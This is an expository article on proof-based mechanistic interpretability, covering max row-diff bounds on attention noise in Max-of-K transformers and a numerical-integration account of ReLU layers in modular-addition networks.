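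The noise term $N$ is small. Its largest entry is just over 1, and entries in the same row differ by at most 1.85. This largest difference averages 1.99 across all 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A difference of 1.85 is about a quarter of the 6.9 that separates neighbouring numbers. After scaling it is 0.33, so the noise changes the attention one number gets relative to another by a factor of at most $e^{0.33} \approx 1.4$, whereas increasing the number by one changes it by a factor of about 3.4.

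To learn that the figure is 1.85, though, the program has to multiply out $N$, which takes as much work as multiplying out $S$ directly. Gross's seminar slides, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, show the four leftover matrices, which look like static, next to the figure 1.85 and the question "How???"

### The max row-diff bound

The best cheap method that Gross and colleagues found is the max row-diff bound. Take a row of numbers $a$ and a matrix $B$. The product $aB$ is another row, and the aim is to limit how much two of its entries can differ. For columns $i$ and $j$,

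$$(aB)_i - (aB)_j = \sum_k a_k\,(B_{k,i} - B_{k,j}) \;\le\; \sum_k \max_{i',j'}\, a_k\,(B_{k,i'} - B_{k,j'}) \;=\; \sum_k |a_k| \max_{i',j'}\,(B_{k,i'} - B_{k,j'}).$$

The first equality writes out the matrix product. The inequality maximizes each term $k$ separately over pairs of columns, whereas the true sum uses the same pair $i, j$ for every $k$. The last equality holds even when $a_k$ is negative, because swapping $i'$ and $j'$ reverses the sign of the difference. The term's maximum is therefore still $|a_k|$ times the largest difference within row $k$ of $B$.

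For a product of two matrices $AB$, one applies this bound to every row of $A$ and takes the largest result. The program computes the difference between the largest and smallest entries in each row of $B$ once, then goes through $A$ once. If $A$ is $n \times m$ and $B$ is $m \times p$, this takes on the order of $nm + mp$ operations, compared with $nmp$ for multiplying the matrices.

Here is a small example:

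$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 6 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries in each row of $AB$ differ by 1, so the true value is 1. The entries in the two rows of $B$ differ by 2 and 3, so the bound is $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 = 7$ for the first row of $A$ and $1 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 = 5$ for the second. The overall bound is the larger of these, 7.

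In the first row, the true difference is $2 \times (3 - 1) + 1 \times (1 - 4) = 4 - 3 = 1$, but the bound drops the minus sign and gives $4 + 3 = 7$. If the 1 at the top right of $A$ were $-1$, the first row of $AB$ would be $(5, -2)$, its entries would differ by 7, and the bound would still be 7. The bound depends only on the sizes of the entries in $A$, so it is the same for both matrices and must be large enough for the worse one. With more than two columns, there is another source of looseness, because different terms can pick different pairs of columns.

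The same argument works for a longer chain of matrices. For a product $A_0 A_1 \cdots A_n$, let $\delta$ be the column of differences between the largest and smallest entries in each row of the last matrix. Applying the triangle inequality at each remaining matrix gives

$$\text{largest difference within a row} \;\le\; \max_r \big(|A_0|\,|A_1| \cdots |A_{n-1}|\,\delta\big)_r,$$

where $|A|$ is the matrix $A$ with every minus sign removed. Working from right to left, each step multiplies a matrix by a single column, so the program uses each weight about once. This recursive version has a cost that is linear in the number of weights. The price is that it discards the signs in all of the matrices, so it rules out any cancellation between terms at every stage of the product.

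### Competing bounds on the same noise

Gross and colleagues tried several ways of bounding how much the entries in a row of $N$ can differ. The last column of the table divides each bound by 6.9 to convert it into steps between neighbouring numbers.

| Method | Operations, on the order of | Limit on the difference | In steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out everything | $v^2d$ | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
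| Max row-diff after peeling further | $vd^2$ | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Max row-diff | $vd^2$ | 7.94 | 1.2 |
| Largest singular value of $N$ | $vd^2$ | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | $vd^2$ | 43 | 6 |
| Recursive max row-diff | $vd$ | 97 | 14 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | $vd$ | 2,732 | 400 |

The largest singular value of $N$ is just under 7.6, and multiplying it by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a bound of 10.7. This bound is nearly six times the true figure because the singular value covers the worst-case vector, which could combine all 64 key tokens, while a difference within a row involves only two.

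Bounding the four leftover matrices separately gives a much looser bound. Their largest singular values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, whose product is about 30, or 43 after multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$. The limit of 10.7 shows that the directions these matrices stretch most don't line up, but the program can only detect this by combining the matrices.

Finding a matrix's largest singular value takes on the order of $vd^2$ operations. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries, is never smaller than that value and takes only one pass through the matrix to compute. Gross and colleagues know of no tighter bound that always holds and can be checked faster than the full decomposition. The norms of the four matrices are a bit over 10, 4, 4 and 10, each more than twice the matrix's largest singular value. Multiplying these overestimates together raises the bound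 from 43 to 2,732. The scores span only about 440 from the smallest number to the largest, so a proof using this bound could not establish which of two numbers gets more attention.

The Frobenius norm is a loose bound on the largest singular value here because the leftovers look like noise. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is close to the largest one only if that one dominates the sum. In the leftover of $Q$, averaged over the 151 networks, the Frobenius norm is 4.4 and the largest singular value is 1.5. With 31 singular values remaining, a typical one is about $4.4/\sqrt{31} \approx 0.8$, so the largest is only about twice the typical one. A square matrix of independent random numbers has about the same ratio. Because no singular value stands out, peeling off more pieces would remove only a little of the noise each time.

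The max row-diff bound does best if the program first multiplies some of the matrices together. Multiplying three of the four, for instance $E_q'\,Q'\,K'^T$, takes on the order of $vd^2$ operations and gives a $64 \times 32$ matrix. The program then applies the bound to this matrix and $\bar{E}'^T$, so it discards signs at only one point in the chain. It can try every way of dividing the chain in two and keep the best result. This gives a limit of 7.94, which is lower than the largest singular value of the whole product. Removing a second piece from $Q$ and $K$ as well lowers the limit to 5.67.

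Gross and colleagues also tried adding a form of the mean+diff trick, but it barely changed the bounds, which became 8.05 and 5.66. The average row of $N$ has a length of only 0.025, so the peeling had already removed nearly everything the rows had in common.

The limit of 5.67 relies on the fact that, once the two leading pieces are removed, no two tokens differ much in any of the 32 coordinates of the network's internal vectors. Gross and colleagues have no comparable statement about how $E_q'$, $Q'$ and $K'$ combine, so they have to multiply them out. They attribute their failure to get below $vd^2$ with a good limit directly to this gap in their understanding.

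Skipping the matrix multiplication and using the recursive version raises the bound to 97, more than fifty times the true value. This bound is looser than 5.67 because it discards the signs in a chain of four matrices instead of two. Later sections cover how fast such gaps grow with depth and width.

### From score errors to accuracy

The noise affects accuracy by widening the gap that the sub-cubic proof requires between the maximum and the smaller numbers. The program doesn't determine the direction of the noise in the scores, so it subtracts the full limit on the noise from the maximum's lead over every smaller number. The smaller numbers must therefore be further below the maximum, by about the number of steps in the last column of the table.

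One can work out roughly what this costs. Suppose that a proof covered exactly the sequences in which every number other than the maximum is at least $g$ below it. Lowering each copy of the maximum by $g - 1$ turns these sequences into ordinary sequences of numbers from 0 to $64 - g$. Their share of all sequences is therefore about

$$\left(\frac{65 - g}{64}\right)^4.$$

For $g = 2$ this is 94%, for $g = 7$ it is 67%, and for $g = 17$ it is 32%.

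The proofs that Gross and colleagues ran are consistent with this. When the partly multiplied-out max row-diff method bounds the attention noise, the average accuracy bound over the 151 networks is 0.675, with a standard deviation of 0.035. The sub-cubic proof that multiplies everything out gets 0.702, so the method that takes less computation lowers the bound by less than three percentage points. With the recursive version, the average falls to 0.316, with a standard deviation of 0.037. In the formula, the bound of 0.675 corresponds to a required gap of 7, and the bound of 0.316 to a required gap of 17. This ten-step difference is roughly what one would expect, since the two limits on the noise in the closely examined network differ by about 13 steps.

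That network's bound with the partly multiplied-out method is 0.784, about three standard deviations above the average across networks. Gross and colleagues say that without mean+diff in the final step, which combines the attention with the other paths, the bound would fall by about 19 percentage points. Another variant, which uses only singular values and apparently also omits mean+diff, has an average bound of 0.284.

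The losses in the bound are similar for longer inputs. When Gross and colleagues trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers, the sub-cubic proof gave an average bound of 0.561, the partly multiplied-out version 0.547 and the linear-cost version 0.322. The attention-score matrix has the same shape for any input length, so the noise term doesn't grow with longer inputs.

At this size, the methods with lower asymptotic complexity save very little computation. The width is half the vocabulary size, so $vd^2$ is only half of $v^2d$, and checking the decompositions adds work. The proof with the partly multiplied-out bound takes about $2^{22}$ FLOPs, twice as many as the sub-cubic proof that multiplies everything out. It would need fewer only if the vocabulary were much larger than the width.

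### The direct path

The direct-path matrix is the product of only two matrices, $E_q$ and the $32 \times 64$ matrix $U$ that turns internal vectors into logits. The max row-diff bound can be computed without multiplying them, in about one pass over their entries.

A variant of the bound makes use of the observation that the last token hardly matters. If the rows of a matrix $A$ are all similar, one can write row $r$ as a common row $h$, such as the average, plus a deviation $D_r$. Let $\delta_k$ again be the difference between the largest and smallest entries in row $k$ of $B$. Then the difference between two entries in any row of $AB$ is at most

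$$\big(\text{largest difference within } hB\big) \;+\; \max_r \sum_k |D_{r,k}|\,\delta_k.$$

The program multiplies the single row $h$ by $B$ exactly, so the first part keeps all its signs. Only the deviations go through the lossy bound. If this version gives a tighter bound than the plain one for some network, it means that the rows of $E_q$ share a large component that $U$ doesn't filter out.

With the direct path bounded this way and the attention scores still multiplied out, the average accuracy bound is 0.633, with a standard deviation of 0.062. Bounding both with less computation gives 0.610, or 0.283 if the attention part uses the recursive version. On average, bounding the direct path lowers the accuracy bound more than bounding the attention noise does at $vd^2$, even though the direct path's entries are so small.

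With singular values alone, the bound falls to about 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. The program separately checks the 64 sequences that repeat one number, adding up the exact contributions for each possible answer. Copying is unreliable for about seven of the smallest numbers, which would leave 57 of these sequences. So the proof seems to cover only sequences of four equal numbers.

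The bound collapses because an error on the direct path enters the proof at a different point. A loose limit on the attention scores raises the required gap, but some sequences always have a larger gap, so the accuracy bound falls gradually. The direct path adds to the logits after the softmax. Even if the maximum gets all the attention, copying puts the right answer ahead by a fixed amount, typically at least 7 points in the closely examined network. If the limit on the direct path's contribution exceeds this lead, a larger gap doesn't help, and the program has to count practically every sequence as wrong. The true contribution is much smaller, since the networks are right 99.9% of the time. A slightly looser limit on the direct path can therefore reduce the accuracy bound from 63% to nothing.

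### The copying matrix

Nobody has yet found a shorter proof for the copying matrix. All hundred sub-cubic strategies multiply it out in full, so each takes at least on the order of $v^2d$ operations, however few it uses for the attention scores and the direct path. Gross and colleagues could not bound the matrix without this multiplication and list the problem as future work.

The max row-diff bound gives an upper limit on how much the entries in a row vary. This is useful for the attention noise and the direct path, where the proof needs to show that something is small. For the copying matrix, the proof needs a lower limit on how far a row's diagonal entry exceeds all the others. The bound can't provide this, because it doesn't determine which entry is largest.

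Peeling doesn't help much either. A matrix that copied perfectly would have equal entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All its singular values would be equal, so a few rank-one pieces couldn't approximate it well. A real copying matrix has to fit 64 numbers through 32 dimensions, so it can't copy perfectly, but it only has to give the right answer the highest score. Two dimensions can be enough for that. If the 64 numbers were placed around a circle and each answer were scored by how closely its direction matched the input's, the right answer would always score highest. A proof could then use the geometry of the circle instead of checking all 4,096 entries.

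It is not known whether the trained networks do anything so tidy. Gross and colleagues attribute their failure to shorten this part at least partly to not understanding how the networks copy in so few dimensions. They suspect that a proof would need a fast way to check convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Each logit is the product of the internal vector with that answer's column of $U$, so whichever way the internal vector points, the highest logit belongs to a corner of the hull of these columns. Gross lists a convex-hull proof in his results table that would reduce the computation for the copying matrix to $vd^2$, but he marks it as work in progress and gives no bound.

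The obstacle in the copying matrix looks more like missing understanding than noise. In the attention-score matrix, subtracting the known pattern leaves something small. Nobody has found a pattern to subtract from the copying matrix, and the entries that the proof cannot summarise are the large ones that do the copying. If someone finds the mechanism, there will probably be a noise term here too, because the copying matrix is also a product of four trained matrices. Gross argues in his slides that a failure to shorten a proof indicates a lack of mechanistic understanding. This is convincing for the copying matrix but harder to accept for the attention noise, where there may be nothing left to understand.

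### Replacing the noise with random numbers

To check whether the attention noise has a hidden pattern, Gross and colleagues compared it with randomness. They first found that the entries of each of the four leftover matrices are distributed close to normally. Then they randomized the entries, multiplied the four matrices together and measured the largest difference within a row of the product, repeating this 100 times. The average was 1.31 both when they shuffled the original entries (standard deviation 0.13) and when they drew new ones from a normal distribution (standard deviation 0.14).

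The network's own figure is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. This compares the variation of the actual noise with that of its random substitutes and doesn't involve any accuracy bound, but it shows that the leftover is not completely structureless. Gross and colleagues traced the difference to the sizes of the errors, which are larger where both the last token and the key token are large numbers. They suggest that this comes from the training data. If the largest of four random numbers is 60, the second-largest is typically about 15 lower, but if the largest is 12, it is only about 3 lower. Errors in the scores therefore matter less for large numbers, so training would do less to remove them.

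Even this small amount of structure makes it unsafe for a proof to treat the leftover weights as random. Assuming random entries and allowing for three standard deviations above the average would give a bound of 1.70 on the difference between entries in a row, which is false for this network. Treating the leftover weights as random can give a good estimate, but it does not give a proof.

However, the structure explains very little of why the low-compute bounds are so loose. It raises the true value from about 1.3 to 1.85, while those bounds range from 5.67 to 2,732. Shuffling a matrix's entries doesn't change its Frobenius norm, so the bound of 2,732 would be the same for the shuffled matrices. The recursive max row-diff bound ignores signs, so it should change only modestly. Most of the overshoot occurs because these methods use so little information about the matrices, and they would overshoot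 even if the entries were random by construction.

Gross and colleagues report this test for only one network and one statistic, the largest difference within a row. They don't report how accurate the network is with the random substitutes in place, although the change in the scores would be small. Passing the test also wouldn't prove that no pattern exists, since a pattern could leave this statistic unchanged. In his slides, Gross describes small noise as a problem that most existing work glosses over, and asks whether anyone even wants it explained.

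The same substitution can be informative when the leftover is larger. Shorter proofs explain less of the network and treat more of its weights as noise. Gross has mentioned very preliminary evidence from networks trained on modular addition, where he and his colleagues randomised the leftovers from proofs of different lengths. The results got steeply worse as the proofs got shorter, much as the proven bounds do. If the leftovers were pure noise, randomising them should have done little harm. Gross concluded that the leftover is structureless but not provably harmless for only a narrow range of explanations. If so, very short proofs about modular addition lose much of their accuracy because they discard weights that the network uses.

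## Modular addition: bounding a nonlinear layer as numerical integration

The Max-of-K networks lack multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers of nonlinear neurons that most transformers have. Gross told Filan that the nonlinear steps seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one MLP layer in a small transformer trained on modular addition. Its central idea had appeared earlier that year in a workshop paper, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024).

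### The task and the network

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, here 59. For example, 20 + 45 = 65 becomes 6. An input is a pair of numbers $a$ and $b$ followed by an equals sign, so there are $59^2 = 3{,}481$ possible inputs. Yip and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the pairs, long enough for it to get all of them right. A computer can quickly run through all the inputs, so one can compare any shorter proof with the exact answer.

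The network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads, internal vectors of 128 numbers and an MLP of 512 neurons. Yip and colleagues fixed the attention at 1/2 for every token, so the heads just average what they read from $a$ and $b$. The only nonlinear step left is in the neurons. Each neuron takes in a number $x$ and returns $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Leaving out some small terms, the logit for the answer $c$ is

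$$\text{logit}_c(a,b) \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{512} L_{c,i}\,\text{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12 u_i(a) + \tfrac12 u_i(b)\big).$$

Here $u_i(a)$ is what the number $a$ adds to the input of neuron $i$, and $L_{c,i}$ is the weight of that neuron's output in the logit for $c$.

Without the ReLU, one could multiply the $L$ and $u$ tables together once and read off every logit as the sum of two entries. The ReLU prevents this because it makes a neuron's output depend on $a$ and $b$ jointly. Yip and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chain of $k$ matrices, each $m \times m$. Without ReLUs, $m^2$ numbers describe the whole chain for any $k$, but with a ReLU between consecutive matrices, all $km^2$ numbers matter.

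Without an explanation of the layer, one has to evaluate all 512 neurons on all 3,481 inputs. Each evaluation takes 128 multiplications, for a total of $3{,}481 \times 512 \times 128$, or about 228 million. Earlier interpretability research had found what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but researchers established that one leads to the other by running the layer on all inputs, which is a brute-force proof. Yip and colleagues aimed for a number of operations proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, which is about 69,000 ignoring constant factors.

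### From numbers to angles

Networks with constant attention add by an algorithm that Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas named "pizza" in 2023. For each frequency $k$, the algorithm first maps the number $a$ to the point $(\cos ka, \sin ka)$ on a circle. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, each multiplied by $2\pi/59$. At frequency 12, adding 1 to $a$ moves the point 12/59 of the way around the circle. Adding 59 always returns the point to where it started, as addition modulo 59 requires.

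The attention heads then average the two points:

$$\tfrac12\big(\cos ka + \cos kb,\ \sin ka + \sin kb\big) = \cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The angle of the average depends on the sum $a+b$, as one would want, but it is only half of $k(a+b)$. The factor in front can also be negative, so two pairs with the same sum may end up on opposite sides of the centre. Doubling the angle fixes both problems, since points that are half a turn apart are a full turn apart after doubling. This is the job of the MLP. Its output is roughly a point at angle $k(a+b)$, and comparing this point with the angle $kc$ of each possible answer gives

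$$\text{logit}_c(a,b) \;\propto\; \sum_k \Big|\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The second cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 12, the answer that is off by 5 scores 0.994, because $12 \times 5 = 60$ is one more than 59. At frequency 18, that same answer scores −0.99. If all four frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 4 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 19, scores 1.9.

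### Each neuron as a rectangle

To find out how the MLP doubles the angle, Yip and colleagues wrote the weights of each neuron as waves, each with a frequency, a size and a phase (the angle at which the wave starts). Nearly every neuron has one dominant frequency, which for most neurons accounts for more than 96% of the variance of the input and more than 98% of the variance of the output weights. The phase of the output wave is almost exactly twice the phase $\phi_i$ of the input wave. The phases of neurons that share a frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle. For frequency 12, neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians apart on average (standard deviation 0.049), which implies about 116 neurons.

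Apart from the factor $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$, the neurons of frequency $k$ together contribute

$$\sum_i w_i\,\text{ReLU}\big[\pm\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi_i\big)\big]\,\cos(kc+2\phi_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the neuron's overall weight and the sign is that of $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$. Each term is a width times a height, or the area of a rectangle. The height is the value of a certain curve at the point $\phi_i$. With many neurons spread around the circle, the rectangles fill the area under the curve, and the sum is close to the integral

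$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\big[\pm\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Approximating an integral by adding up rectangles is called numerical integration, or quadrature. The right-hand side is the cosine that the pizza algorithm needs.

The identity takes a few lines to check. Take the plus sign and write $\theta = \phi + \tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)$. The ReLU is nonzero only where $\cos\theta$ is positive, from $-\pi/2$ to $\pi/2$, and the second cosine becomes $\cos(2\theta + k(c-a-b))$. Expanding it leaves two integrals. The one containing $\cos\theta\sin 2\theta$ is zero, because positive and negative values of $\theta$ cancel. The other is

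$$\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\,\cos2\theta\,d\theta,$$

and the remaining integral is 2/3. With the minus sign the curve shifts by half a turn, which doesn't change the area.

The substitution moves $a$, $b$ and $c$ out of the integral. Gross told Filan that this is the source of the compression, because choosing a different answer $c$ amounts to reshuffling the neurons around the circle, so every input looks the same after relabelling the neurons. The proof then only needs to show that one fixed integral is positive. Gross added that this argument hardly depends on which nonlinear function the neurons use.

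### A bound that does not run the inputs

A real network has finitely many neurons, and their rectangles are uneven. A proof has to bound the difference between the sum over neurons and the integral for all 3,481 input pairs and 59 possible answers, without computing the sum for each combination.

Yip and colleagues first split the ReLU into two halves, $\text{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac{|x|}{2}$. For a neuron's main frequency, the $x/2$ half integrates to zero and the $|x|/2$ half produces the whole answer. They bound only the $|x|/2$ half. The $x/2$ half is linear, so one can store its effect as a table with a row for each answer and a column for each input number. Filling in that table requires multiplying two matrices, which takes more than one operation per weight.

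Leaving out the constant 1/2, the curve to integrate is

$$h(\phi) = \big|\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\big|\,\cos(kc+2\phi),$$

and its integral over the circle is $\tfrac43\cos(k(a+b-c))$. Now sort the neurons of one frequency by phase and lay their rectangles end to end, scaled so that the widths add up to a full turn. Rectangle $i$ runs from $v_{i-1}$ to $v_i$ and has height $h(\phi_i)$. The total error is at most

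$$\sum_i\int_{v_{i-1}}^{v_i}\big|h(x)-h(\phi_i)\big|\,dx \;\le\; \sum_i\int_{v_{i-1}}^{v_i}2\,|x-\phi_i|\,dx.$$

The left side sums the absolute values of the errors. The inequality holds because the slope of $h$ never exceeds 2 in absolute value, whatever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are, so $h(x)$ differs from $h(\phi_i)$ by at most $2|x-\phi_i|$. The right side doesn't depend on the input, so one pass over the neurons gives a bound that holds for every pair and every answer.

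Each integral on the right equals $(v_i-\phi_i)^2+(v_{i-1}-\phi_i)^2$ if $\phi_i$ lies inside its own rectangle, and the absolute difference between the two squares if it lies outside. The paper swaps these two formulas. A phase can fall outside its rectangle because each rectangle's position depends on the total width of the rectangles before it, so a run of wide or narrow rectangles pushes the later ones out of place.

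Two adjustments tighten the limit. The curve $h$ repeats, so the rectangles can start at any point on the circle, and the program picks the best start. Since $h$ repeats every half turn, the program can also fold one half of the circle onto the other, which makes the rectangles narrower. For frequency 12, this lowers the limit from 0.59 to 0.46.

A second error comes from neurons whose output phase $\psi_i$ is not exactly $2\phi_i$. Changing the angle inside a cosine by some amount changes the cosine by no more than that amount, so this error is at most $\sum_i w_i|\psi_i - 2\phi_i|$, with $w_i$ scaled as above. Computing this bound also takes one pass over the neurons.

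Yip and colleagues divide the total error bound by the average size of the integral, which is $\tfrac43$ times the average of a cosine's absolute value, or about 0.85. They call a bound non-vacuous if this relative error is below 1, because at 1 or above, assuming that the neurons contribute nothing would do as well. Once the frequency, phase and width of each neuron are known, the whole calculation takes on the order of $d_{\text{mlp}} + p$ operations, for $d_{\text{mlp}} = 512$ neurons and $p = 59$. Finding the average takes about one operation per possible sum.

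### How far the bound is from the measured error

These are the relative errors for each frequency in the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely. The last two rows split the bound into its two sources. Their values are the paper's absolute figures divided by 0.85, so the sums can be off by 0.01.

| Relative error | Freq. 12 | Freq. 18 | Freq. 21 | Freq. 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on all inputs | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
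| Proven bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Part of the bound from the rectangles | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Part of the bound from phase mismatch | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

All four bounds are below 1, but they are 11 to 16 times the measured error. The paper defines measured error over the rectangles only, so that error is more comparable to the third row, which is about 9 to 13 times as large.

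Most of the gap comes from the rectangles, and a large gap would remain even if they were perfectly regular, because the errors on the two sides of each $\phi_i$ nearly cancel and the bound does not account for this. For the curve $|\cos\phi|\cos 2\phi$, whose integral is 1.333, 24 equally weighted neurons spaced evenly around the circle give a rectangle sum of 1.357, an error of 0.02. The bound is 0.82, since it allows the steepest possible slope everywhere and adds up all errors as if they had the same sign. With 116 neurons, the error falls to about 0.001 and the bound to 0.17.

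The real layout is irregular. For frequency 12, the rectangles alone give a bound of 0.59 before folding, compared with 0.17 for evenly spaced neurons. Roughly 0.4 of the 0.59 therefore comes from assuming the worst case for each irregular phase and width. The measured error, in the same units, is only about 0.04. Irregularity does make the network's integration less accurate, but it raises the bound about ten times as much as it raises the error.

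Yip and colleagues know that a better bound would have to use the cancellation between neighboring errors. The sum counts a stretch of the curve too heavily where the rectangles crowd together and too lightly where they are sparse, so the errors partly cancel when a crowded stretch lies next to a sparse one. The researchers don't know how to compute this cancellation efficiently, and the bounds they got by tracking the density of the rectangles were too crude to use. Gross told Filan that the bounds were "kind of bad" and that they know which points the network picked, but not why those points approximate the integral as well as they do.

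The max row-diff bound on the attention noise in the Max-of-K networks lost the cancellation between terms in the same way. That noise was a small leftover beside the main computation, but here the part that is hard to summarise is the placement of the neurons that perform the main computation. Nobody has settled whether this placement is noise from training or follows a rule that a proof could exploit.

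The result also depends on treating the two halves of the ReLU separately. Yip and colleagues repeated the calculation for the whole ReLU, where the average size of the integral is half as large, about 0.42. The bound for frequency 12 is then 0.55, a relative error of 1.3, so the bound is vacuous. For the other three frequencies, the relative error is between 0.8 and 0.95.

### Other training runs

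To check whether the pattern held beyond one network, Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and its output, and in another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons are exceptions. They calculated the error only for the 100 networks without exceptions. In 78 of these, the output phases follow the doubling rule closely at every key frequency ($R^2$ above 0.9). Only 54 have roughly evenly spread phases, by the lenient test that the average gap between neighbouring phases exceeds the standard deviation of the gaps.

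The 100 networks give 358 pairs of a network and a frequency. In 295 of these pairs (82%), all the measured errors are below 0.1. For those 295, the median bound is 47% of the average size of the integral, and 99% of the bounds are non-vacuous. Yip and colleagues conclude that the proof works whenever the network integrates numerically. This conclusion covers networks selected for fitting the description. The paper gives no bound for the networks that did not meet the condition for the calculation, which were about a third of the total.

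### What the bound leaves out

The paper bounds the error of half of one layer, frequency by frequency, and compares that error with an average. It does not prove how accurate the network is.

This is still far from an accuracy bound. Suppose that $a = b$, so that the factor $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$ is 1 for every frequency, and that the four groups of neurons have equal strength. Each frequency then adds at most $4/3$ to the score of the right answer, which leads its closest rival by 2.8. The proven errors of the four frequencies add up to 1.86. A proof has to allow for the right answer scoring 1.86 too low and the rival 1.86 too high, a total of 3.7. That exceeds the lead, so the bound could not show that the network gets such an input right. If the errors of the rectangles could be bounded as tightly as they can be measured, the total would be 0.9 even with the full allowance for phase mismatch,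 and the bound would be tight enough.

The calculation also omits several parts of the network that Yip and colleagues say a complete bound on the layer would need to include: the main-frequency part of the $x/2$ half, which vanishes in the integral but not in a finite sum; the constant offsets that the network adds inside the neurons; and the small contributions that pass directly from the inputs to the neurons or around the MLP to the logits. In most of the 151 networks, what passes around the MLP from the attention heads accounts for less than 3% of the variance of the logits, but a proof must still account for it. They also leave for later a description of the layer that takes fewer than $p \times d_{\text{mlp}}$ steps to check, and a description of the whole network that takes time proportional to its size.

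They propose to complete the work by splitting every weight matrix into an idealised part and a noise term, much as Gross and colleagues did for the attention scores, and bounding the noise terms at various levels of computation, but they did not carry this out.

The most interesting omission so far is the other frequencies in a neuron's input. If the interpretation were complete without them, the logits should follow the pizza formula, with its factor $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$. Yip and colleagues found that this formula fits the network's logits with an $R^2$ of 0.86, while the formula without the factor fits with 0.98. The latter belongs to the "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 in a network with ordinary attention. When Yip and colleagues kept only the $|x|/2$ half of each ReLU, the pizza formula fit better, with 0.99 against 0.85 for clock, so the $x/2$ half also affects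 the form of the logits.

They traced the effect to the second-largest frequency in each neuron, which is almost always double the main one. Neurons of frequency 12 have a little of frequency 24, and neurons of frequency 22 have a little of 15, which is the same as 44 because a cosine wave can't tell 44 steps out of 59 from 15 steps in the other direction. The phase follows a rule too: it is about twice the main phase plus half a turn. Putting this into the integral gives an extra contribution to the logits proportional to

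$$-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\cos\big(k(a-b)\big)\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The pizza formula is weakest when $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$ is near zero, because the right answer's logit is then barely larger than the others. In exactly those cases $\cos(k(a-b))$ is near −1, and the extra contribution from the small second frequency favours the right answer, compensating for the weakness of the main frequency.

A researcher who had stopped at the main frequency would have treated this pattern as noise, and a proof would have had to assume the worst case for it. The pattern fits Gross's preliminary remark that randomising what shorter proofs about modular addition leave unexplained does severe damage. But Yip and colleagues found a phase rule for the third-largest frequency only in one special case, where the frequencies of two groups of neurons share a multiple, and they found no pattern in the fourth.

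### Later work on modular addition

Researchers have kept using modular addition as a test case, but none of the work from 2025 and 2026 discussed below proves an accuracy bound for a trained modular-addition network with less computation than running every pair. The new theorems concern idealised networks or whole classes of networks.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that networks built from ideal cosine or square waves with random phases almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons goes to infinity. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar statement for ReLU networks in which the two inputs have independent random phases and the output phase is their sum. If the two input phases were equal, the output phase would be twice the input phase, which is the doubling rule that Yip and colleagues found.

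These proofs work because the phases are random and independent, so the neurons' errors average out as the network grows. A trained network has one fixed set of phases, and Yip and colleagues could not show with little computation that the neurons' errors cancel.

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) uses learning theory. It proves that a network whose neurons compute sines can add any fixed number of terms exactly with two neurons, while a ReLU network needs a number of neurons proportional to the number of terms. It also bounds the error of every sine network of a fixed width that fits its training data, with high probability over the choice of that data. This guarantees that a network that fits enough examples, roughly in proportion to $p$, will also do well on new ones. But the bound is the same for a cleanly trained network and a messy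 one with the same training score.

Researchers still measure how well a particular trained circuit adds by running it. *Assign and Add* (2026), for example, reports on a transformer that does modular addition with variables as well as constants. The part of the transformer that does the adding was 99.94% accurate when run on all pairs of constants.

Some trained networks that do ordinary arithmetic have proofs that cover every input. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) mentions a recurrent network, one that processes its input step by step, that adds numbers of any length and has a correctness proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proof comes from a code repository that nobody has peer-reviewed and whose description credits AI agents with writing and reviewing the proofs. Training supervised the carry digit at every step, and a variant supervised only at the end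 remained unproven. The proven network's forward pass is "hard", meaning that it uses discrete values, which probably explains much of the difference. If a network moves between a finite number of states, one can check each state exactly, and no small errors add up.

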